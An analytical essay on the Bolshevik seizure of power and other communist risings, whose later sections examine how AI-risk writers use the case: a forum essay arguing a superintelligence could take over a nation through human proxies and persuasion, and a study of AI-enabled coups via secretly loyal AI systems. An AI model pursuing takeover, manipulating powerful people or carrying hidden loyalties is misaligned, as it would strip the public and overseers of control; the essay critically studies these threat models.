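The Hamburg rising of October 1923 began by mistake. Peterson, in *A Social Analysis of KPD Supporters*, explains that the German Communists had planned for a general strike to lead to a national insurrection. When the Social Democrats refused to back the strike, the party's leaders called the insurrection off, but a courier had already taken the order to Hamburg. The rebels in Barmbek and neighbouring districts, where most of the fighting took place, started with 19 rifles and 27 revolvers, but they captured 17 police stations. Neuberg attributes this to careful scouting and planning, and to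 the police being asleep.

In Hamburg, the party relied on its own paramilitaries and did not try to mobilise all its followers, although some local people helped to build barricades. Neuberg calls Hamburg a rising of the masses, but Peterson disagrees and has better evidence. Hamburg also differed from 1917 in that the German army had no soldiers' committees and no mutinies, according to the socialist outlet Counterfire.

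Canton (now Guangzhou) came closer to the Petrograd pattern. In December 1927 the Chinese Communists had a regiment of the army on their side, and the local general's main forces were away fighting a rival. The rebels took most of the city, but then the general's troops came back.

| Attempt | Size of the force | State of the army | How long power lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1919 | None needed to take office | Old army had largely broken up | 133 days | Romanian army defeated Kun's new Red Army |
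| Bavaria, 1919 | Perhaps 10,000 to 20,000, mostly armed after the takeover | Munich's units divided, but the national government had loyal troops | Under four weeks | Army and Freikorps took Munich |
| Hamburg, 1923 | About 250 to 300 armed men | Loyal, though mostly elsewhere; the police fought | About two days, in a few districts | The party called it off |
| Tallinn, 1924 | 227 at the start | Some units neutral, enough loyal | Under six hours, in parts of the city | Cadets, troops and police retook the buildings |
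| Canton, 1927 | One regiment of about 1,200 and a few thousand Red Guards | One regiment rebelled; the main forces stayed loyal | About 58 hours | Returning troops retook the city and killed thousands |

Five cases are too few to show how disaffected an army has to be before a rising can succeed, and they differ in too many other ways, including the size of the country, the quality of the leaders and the part played by foreign armies. The Tallinn rising was so badly organised that it might have failed against a much weaker garrison. Communists did take Shanghai in March 1927, when their Nationalist allies were advancing and the local warlord's army was in retreat. Three weeks later the Nationalists turned on the Communists and massacred them.

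These cases are strong evidence against the idea that technique is enough. They also suggest that taking a city is easier than holding it. The rebels in Budapest, Munich and Canton all governed for a time, then lost to an army from outside.

### Kerensky, Moscow and the railwaymen

The Bolsheviks faced the same danger within days. Kerensky had reached the headquarters of the Northern front, where he found one general, Pyotr Krasnov, willing to march on Petrograd. Krasnov set out with only about 700 Cossacks, and most of the other units Kerensky called for refused or never arrived. On 29 October officer cadets rose in the capital in support and briefly recaptured the telephone exchange, but Red Guards, soldiers and sailors defeated them the same day. The next day a much larger Bolshevik force stopped Krasnov at Pulkovo, just south of the city. His Cossacks then agreed to hand Kerensky over,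 but he escaped disguised as a sailor.

The seizure of power was far bloodier in Moscow, where the Bolsheviks had prepared less. Cadets and officers loyal to the city council captured the Kremlin on 28 October. The Bolsheviks won on 2 November, after nearly a week of street fighting in which they shelled the Kremlin and several hundred people died.

Meanwhile the railway union's executive threatened to stop the trains unless the socialist parties formed a government together. The union could delay either side's troops, so Lenin let Kamenev negotiate. Once Krasnov had lost and the Bolsheviks had taken Moscow, Lenin needed a deal much less. Five members of the Central Committee, including Kamenev and Zinoviev, resigned in protest. The party's moderates feared that ruling alone would lead to "political terror", a phrase quoted in New Left Review's review of Rabinowitch's *The Bolsheviks in Power*.

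Rabinowitch largely blames Lenin for the talks' failure. The reviewer doubts they could have succeeded anyway, because the Mensheviks and the right wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries wanted a broad democratic government, while the Bolsheviks and Left Socialist Revolutionaries insisted on excluding the propertied classes. Some of the moderates' negotiators had also demanded a government without Lenin or Trotsky.

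### Money, police and the Constituent Assembly

The new commissars found the ministries nearly empty because the civil servants had gone on strike. The State Bank refused to release funds to a government it did not recognise. In mid-November the Bolsheviks sent armed men to the bank and obtained five million roubles, and in December they nationalised the private banks. The strike faded over the winter as the officials' savings ran out, and many returned to work.

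The strike also gave the government a reason to create the Cheka, a political police force, on 7 December. Its first head, Felix Dzerzhinsky, started with a few dozen staff. Local branches spread during 1918. After an attempt on Lenin's life that August, the Cheka shot thousands of people in a campaign the government openly called the Red Terror.

In December the Left Socialist Revolutionaries joined the cabinet, taking the ministries of agriculture and justice among others. They brought the Bolsheviks a following in the villages, which the Bolsheviks had lacked most. The alliance also meant that the Bolsheviks were no longer governing alone when the Constituent Assembly met on 5 January 1918.

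That day soldiers fired on a march supporting the Assembly, killing at least a dozen people. The deputies elected Chernov chairman and voted 237 to 146 against considering a Bolshevik declaration that recognised soviet power. The Bolsheviks walked out, and the Left Socialist Revolutionaries followed. Shortly before five in the morning, the commander of the guard, a sailor named Anatoly Zheleznyakov, told Chernov to end the sitting because the guard was tired. When the deputies returned later that day, they found the building locked.

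Lenin argued that the soviets were a higher form of democracy, and that the voters had chosen from party lists drawn up before the Socialist Revolutionaries split. The second point had some merit, but he could have called new elections and did not. No regiment came out to defend the Constituent Assembly, and the Socialist Revolutionaries would not ask their sympathisers in the garrison to come out armed.

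### Peace and civil war

Zinoviev and Kamenev had warned that soldiers would not stay to fight a revolutionary war, and by early 1918 most of the old army had gone home. Lenin wanted to accept Germany's peace terms, but many leading Bolsheviks wanted to fight on, and Trotsky proposed to stop fighting without signing anything. On 18 February, by the Western calendar that Russia had just adopted, the Germans resumed their advance and met hardly any resistance. Lenin threatened to resign, and the Central Committee accepted the terms by seven votes to four, with four abstentions.

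Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed on 3 March, the government gave up Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the Baltic provinces, with about a third of the old empire's people. The treaty gave the government time, and Germany's defeat in November cancelled it. But it also ended the coalition, because the Left Socialist Revolutionaries left the cabinet in protest. In July their members killed the German ambassador in Moscow, by then the capital, and their armed supporters took the telegraph office. The Bolsheviks put the revolt down within about a day, relying mainly on a division of Latvian riflemen.

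By then a full civil war had begun. The government had founded the Red Army in January as a volunteer force, but too few men joined, so in the summer it turned to conscription. The army grew to about three million men by the end of 1919 and more than five million by the end of 1920, although only a small part of it fought at the front and men deserted in enormous numbers. Many peasants hated having their grain seized but still preferred the Bolsheviks to the White generals, whom they expected to bring back the landlords.

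Trotsky, who now ran the army, could not find enough trained commanders among the Bolsheviks. Between 1918 and 1920 he took in nearly 50,000 former tsarist officers and more than 200,000 former sergeants and corporals. He set political commissars to watch the officers and threatened to arrest their families if they changed sides. The army also stopped electing its commanders and brought back the death penalty. The Bolsheviks now relied on the discipline that soldiers' committees had destroyed, although they had won over the garrison by supporting those committees.

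At most a few tens of thousands of people had taken an active part in seizing Petrograd, but three years later the regime depended on millions. Besides the army, it had the Cheka, which by most estimates numbered more than 200,000 including its troops. Pipes put the number of state employees at about 2.4 million by mid-1921, roughly four times as many as in 1917. Many served for a ration or because they had no choice, so their numbers are a poor measure of the regime's popularity. But the regime could not have survived if they had all stayed at home, as the Petrograd garrison largely had in October 1917.

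*Violence to Velvet* (2017), an article on revolutions since 1917, puts the civil war's death toll at 10.5 million, compared with two million Russian deaths in the First World War. In March 1921 the sailors of Kronstadt, who had been among the Bolsheviks' most reliable supporters in 1917, rose to demand free elections to the soviets. The government sent tens of thousands of troops across the ice to crush them. It also stopped requisitioning grain and let peasants sell their surplus, because force alone no longer kept the countryside under control.

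### Did Lenin plan one-party rule?

Rabinowitch argued in a lecture in Berlin in 2010 that the Bolsheviks took office without a worked-out idea of how they would govern. In his account, the party and the soviets changed as leaders met one emergency after another by doing whatever they thought would keep them in power. He had originally wanted *Price of Survival* as the title of his history of their first year, *The Bolsheviks in Power*. He thinks the change was still incomplete and reversible at the end of that year. *Violence to Velvet* takes a similar view of the terror, treating foreign intervention as its catalyst.

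Pipes rejected this kind of explanation, as did Martin Malia in *The Soviet Tragedy* (1994). They accused historians like Rabinowitch of using social conditions to explain what political leaders had chosen to do. They argued that Lenin meant to impose a dictatorship from the start and that the crises gave him the opportunity.

The dates support them up to a point. The government began closing hostile newspapers two days after taking power. It outlawed the main liberal party in November, founded the Cheka in December and dispersed the Constituent Assembly in January, all before the civil war grew large. Rabinowitch himself says that Lenin insisted on overthrowing Kerensky before the Congress of Soviets met because he wanted to prevent a coalition in which moderate socialists would have had real influence.

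The Bolsheviks' refusal to govern with the moderates does not show that they planned to abolish every other party. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries sat in Lenin's cabinet for three months and left by choice. Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries kept their seats in the soviets' national executive until June 1918, when the Bolsheviks expelled them after losing a string of local soviet elections that spring. The timing suggests that the Bolsheviks had been willing to tolerate opponents who could not beat them.

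Some of the emergencies were internal. When the Bolsheviks closed the Constituent Assembly, they gave the Socialist Revolutionaries a cause to fight for. In June 1918 some of the Assembly's deputies set up a rival government on the Volga in the Assembly's name, with its own army.

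## How writers on AI use the case

Writers on AI who mention the October Revolution mostly do so briefly, in forum posts. They cite it as evidence that a small group once took over a huge country, so a small group using AI, or an AI system working through people, might do the same. Some describe it as a decapitation strike by a disciplined vanguard that was better informed than its opponents. This account is close to Malaparte's and, like his, leaves out the garrison.

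*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the main study of how AI could help someone seize a state. It draws mostly on military coups and on elected leaders who dismantled the checks on their own power, rather than on the Bolshevik seizure of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, chose the conquistadors in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Chile is also cited, because its armed forces overthrew an elected president in a single day in 1973.

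The winners in these precedents started with advantages that the Bolsheviks did not have at the beginning of 1917. Cortés had thousands of local allies and weapons his opponents lacked, and Chile's generals already commanded the troops. The Bolsheviks' victory therefore appeals to writers who want to show how much a small group can achieve through persuasion and organisation.

### The argument from Lenin

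*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, makes the most explicit use of the case. It grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought that power works roughly like an efficient market, in which people notice new tricks and adapt to them, so nobody can hack a society the way they can hack a computer. The writer replies by pointing to Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte and saying "if he could do it so can an ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Such a system could choose a human proxy, or more realistically several, and help them take over a nation. The writer expects that a superintelligence would have faster routes to power, and uses the dictators only to show that at least one route exists.

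The essay considers the objection that even dictators never fully took over, because other people always constrained them. It answers that an AI would need no more power than dictators had. They could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, and Stalin got the atomic bomb this way. An AI would need only enough control to have people build whatever would let it manage without them.

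The answer works for Stalin in 1949 but not for Lenin in 1917, who had to send armed men to get money from the State Bank. More than thirty years passed between the seizure of Petrograd and the Soviet bomb, during which the regime fought a civil war and came to employ millions of people. If an AI needed the kind of power Stalin had, taking the capital would be an early step.

The essay spends longer on the objection that these men were lucky: Lenin happened to live at a time when one person could have enormous influence, and nobody can arrange that in advance. The essay argues that people can destabilize a stable society, and that much of Leninism is advice on how to do it. Lenin failed for years until the war gave him an opening, but an AI could wait too. It could also back many proxies and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay predicts many crises, since AI itself may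 cause mass unemployment. It also notes that Lenin and Hitler were unusually open about wanting power and wrote about their plans years ahead, which suggests skill as well as luck.

Lenin's own record only partly supports this. In January 1917 he told young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell less than two months later, and Lenin had done almost nothing to cause it. His published plans had not described October either. From 1905 until he changed his mind in 1917, he argued that Russia would first go through a democratic revolution that left capitalism in place. He was very good at recognising an opportunity and pressing his party to take it, but he did not create this one.

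### Backing many candidates

Imperial Germany tried something like the essay's strategy of backing several proxies. During the First World War it helped Irish republicans, Indian nationalists and Finnish separatists as well as Russian revolutionaries, and in the spring of 1917 it let Lenin cross its territory by train. The Irish rising of 1916 failed within a week, but Lenin took Russia out of the war. So a patron that backs several proxies can benefit even if only one of them succeeds.

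However, Germany could not control Lenin once he was in power. His government encouraged revolution in Berlin and renounced the peace treaty as soon as Germany lost the war. An AI working through human proxies would face the same problem unless it understood them much better than the German foreign ministry understood Lenin. According to the essay, AI surveillance is likely to help future dictators control their subordinates. It might also help an AI control the dictator.

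The Comintern backed many candidates too. Its failures in the 1920s made later attempts harder, because governments learned from them. After the Tallinn rising, for example, Estonia revived its volunteer defence league. An AI whose proxies kept failing would probably alert its opponents in the same way, so it could not count on later attempts having the same chance of success. But one of the Comintern's early efforts did eventually succeed. The Chinese Communist Party, which it had helped to found in 1921, took power in 1949.

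People also remember Lenin better than the many revolutionaries who failed, which makes seizing power look easier than it is. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, about half, succeeded. They counted only attempts by soldiers and other members of the state's own elite, and left out plots that never reached an open attempt. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studies military coups, found that senior commanders succeeded about two-thirds of the time and the lowest ranks less than a third. Outsiders like Lenin probably do even worse, though nobody has a good count.

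The essay also barely discusses the Bolshevik party and its many members in the factories and regiments. One reader suggested that an AI could bring together talented people who would not otherwise cooperate, and that even five people who trusted each other through a shared AI would be formidable. Such a group might replace the Central Committee, but it would not replace soldiers elected by their own regiments.

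### What persuasion can do

According to the essay's title, an AI would need to be only slightly better than people at persuasion. AI has already passed that mark in written conversation. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study of how well AI can change people's views on policy and how much they give to charity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI reliably beat human experts. People could match the AI only when the researchers placed artificial limits on it.

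This result weakens the doubt of another of the essay's readers, who expected superhuman persuasion to arrive long after superhuman mathematics because evolution has shaped people to persuade each other much more than to do mathematics.

The experiments did not test the essay's more worrying scenario, in which an AI wins over a few unusually powerful people. The essay suggests that the heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets, because their products reach almost a billion people and write software that runs nearly everywhere. It also points to "AI psychosis", in which some users come to act on behalf of a chatbot's persona and against their own interests. It acknowledges that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, and only supposes that better models would affect other people too. Average results from thousands of ordinary users cannot show how a particular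 executive would respond to months of skilled attention from an AI.

In 1917 agitators stopped an army by talking Kornilov's troops out of marching on Petrograd. But many of those soldiers had not known that their general had broken with the government, and they had little wish to fight for him once they found out. The agitators also chose their messengers carefully, sending a delegation of Muslims to a division recruited in the Caucasus. A third reader of the essay similarly argued that the same words persuade differently depending on who speaks them, and that much influence comes from social pressure.

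Opponents of a takeover would have persuasive AI as well. In 1917 every party could send speakers to the barracks, and the Bolsheviks gained their lead there partly because no other major party tried as hard. An AI, or a person using one, would have a comparable advantage only if rivals lacked similar systems or didn't use them.

One reader asked what an AI would do with its new power if it had persuaded a whole country but still needed people to run the power stations and factories. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could run everything, and only then take over. In that scenario, persuasion is mainly a way to reach the point where the AI no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

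### Doing without collaborators

*AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people who seize power with AI's help. Its central claim is that AI could remove their need for human cooperation. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, one person or a few people could take over a state with hardly any supporters.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three conditions that would make takeover by a small group more likely. The leaders of a government, army or company might replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, whereas human staff would also have owed loyalty to the law. Someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that everyone else trusts, which behave normally until they have a chance to help that person. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is much better at strategy,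 weapons development or hacking than anything its opponents can use.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the podcaster Daniel Filan asked Davidson how AI would change the kinds of coup that already happen. Davidson thinks military coups are very rare in mature democracies. He worries more about executive coups, in which a head of government gradually removes the limits on their power, and gives Venezuela as the clearest example. Leaders who try this now have to keep a broad coalition, so they need a plausible ideology and cannot be too brazen. AI systems doing officials' jobs would carry out instructions more readily. The most extreme case he describes is a robot that can fully replace a soldier. Troops in the United States are strongly attached to the Constitution, but he says it might be legal under current law to program military robots simply to obey the president.

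He also mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because much of society was dissatisfied with it and the country could not function without those people. He suggests that a junta with capable enough AI could replace them.

The Bolsheviks needed many different people to cooperate, or at least not to interfere. The table compares what they needed with what AI would have to supply if Davidson is right.

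| Group | What the Bolsheviks needed from them | What AI would supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Garrison soldiers | Most had to ignore headquarters and stay in barracks, while a few thousand acted | Robots loyal to one leader, or a secretly loyal minority among systems that stay passive |
| Railwaymen | To hold up Kornilov's troops, and not to rush Kerensky's to the capital | Automated transport that takes no side of its own |
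| Clerks and officials | To keep the ministries and banks working, which many refused to do for weeks | Systems that do office work and cannot strike |
| Former tsarist officers | To train and command the Red Army | Military planning and expertise |
| Voters and party members | To win majorities in the soviets and make the new government look legitimate | Mass persuasion, or enough force to make support unnecessary |

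These substitutes would not all arrive together. AI can take over office work long before it can take over a railway or an infantry regiment, because those also need machines that work reliably in the physical world. A leader who had automated the ministries but not the army would be safe from a strike like the one in 1917 but would still depend on soldiers. Soldiers mattered most in October, and the Bolsheviks needed very few of them to act.

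### Why soldiers stand aside

Davidson takes his account of how soldiers behave in a coup from Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014). Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana. In Singh's theory, soldiers above all want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. He rejected the idea that a coup goes to the stronger side, like a battle, or to the more popular side, like an election.

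Even soldiers who hate a government will usually obey it as long as they expect everyone else to. To change that expectation, the plotters announce that they have already won and back this up with visible signs of control, such as holding important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, more soldiers believe the claim and obey them, which makes it true. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an army could succeed in this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because those soldiers would not know they were the majority.

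The July Days fit the theory very well, since most of the Petrograd garrison stayed neutral until the government looked likely to win. In October the Bolsheviks benefited from the same kind of behaviour. The Military Revolutionary Committee announced its victory many hours before it took the Winter Palace. By then the government's few defenders had good reason to think they were alone, and many of them left.

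Even the proportions are close to Davidson's if Trotsky's estimate of the number who took part is right. But that estimate includes Red Guards and sailors, and it may be far too high.

The theory works less well for the mass of the garrison. It assumes that soldiers do not know what their comrades think, because asking is dangerous. But soldiers in Petrograd had spent eight months electing committees, arguing in open meetings and voting on resolutions. By late October anyone who followed these votes could see that most regiments would not fight for Kerensky. There was no loyal majority for the Bolsheviks to trick into thinking it was alone. The Bolsheviks were less open about what would replace Kerensky, since many of the soldiers who stood aside expected a government of all the socialist parties.

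Davidson also applies Singh's reasoning to AI systems. He told Filan that if a tenth of them were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the tenth would be enough. In Petrograd, most of the garrison did nothing, which let the people who were prepared to act take the city. A military AI could help plotters in the same way if its designer made it passive, as a designer might well do out of caution. In Tallinn, a passive battalion did not help the rebels, because a few hundred cadets and police fought back. Passive systems would therefore protect a government only if it had other defenders willing and able to resist.

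### Whom does a soldier's refusal protect?

Many writers on AI treat human soldiers as a safeguard that automation would remove. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a broad version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about people losing influence slowly and without a coup. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, work, and staff the army and police. Even a harsh government has to worry that its security forces will refuse an order. If machines did this work, rulers would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

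Soldiers who are free to disobey can abandon a democracy as easily as a dictatorship. In 1917 Russian soldiers' refusal to obey orders brought down the tsar in February and, in October, a cabinet that was about to hold the freest national election Russia had ever had. In January 1918 no regiment came out to defend the parliament that election produced.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues claim only that dependence on people forces rulers to respond to them, and events in Russia mostly support this. When Kerensky kept the war going and put off land reform, his soldiers stopped obeying him and let the Bolsheviks, who promised peace and land, take over. In 1921 unrest forced even Lenin's government to stop seizing grain. A government with a large automated army would have had less reason to make that concession.

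Such an army would also have made October much harder. If Kerensky had commanded troops that always obeyed the head of government, the Military Revolutionary Committee could not have taken the garrison from him. But Nicholas II would have had the same troops in February, so Kerensky would probably never have held office. The automated forces that worry Davidson would mainly help people already in power. An outsider in Lenin's position would have to win over whoever built or controlled the machines, and there might be far fewer of them than there were soldiers in the Petrograd garrison.
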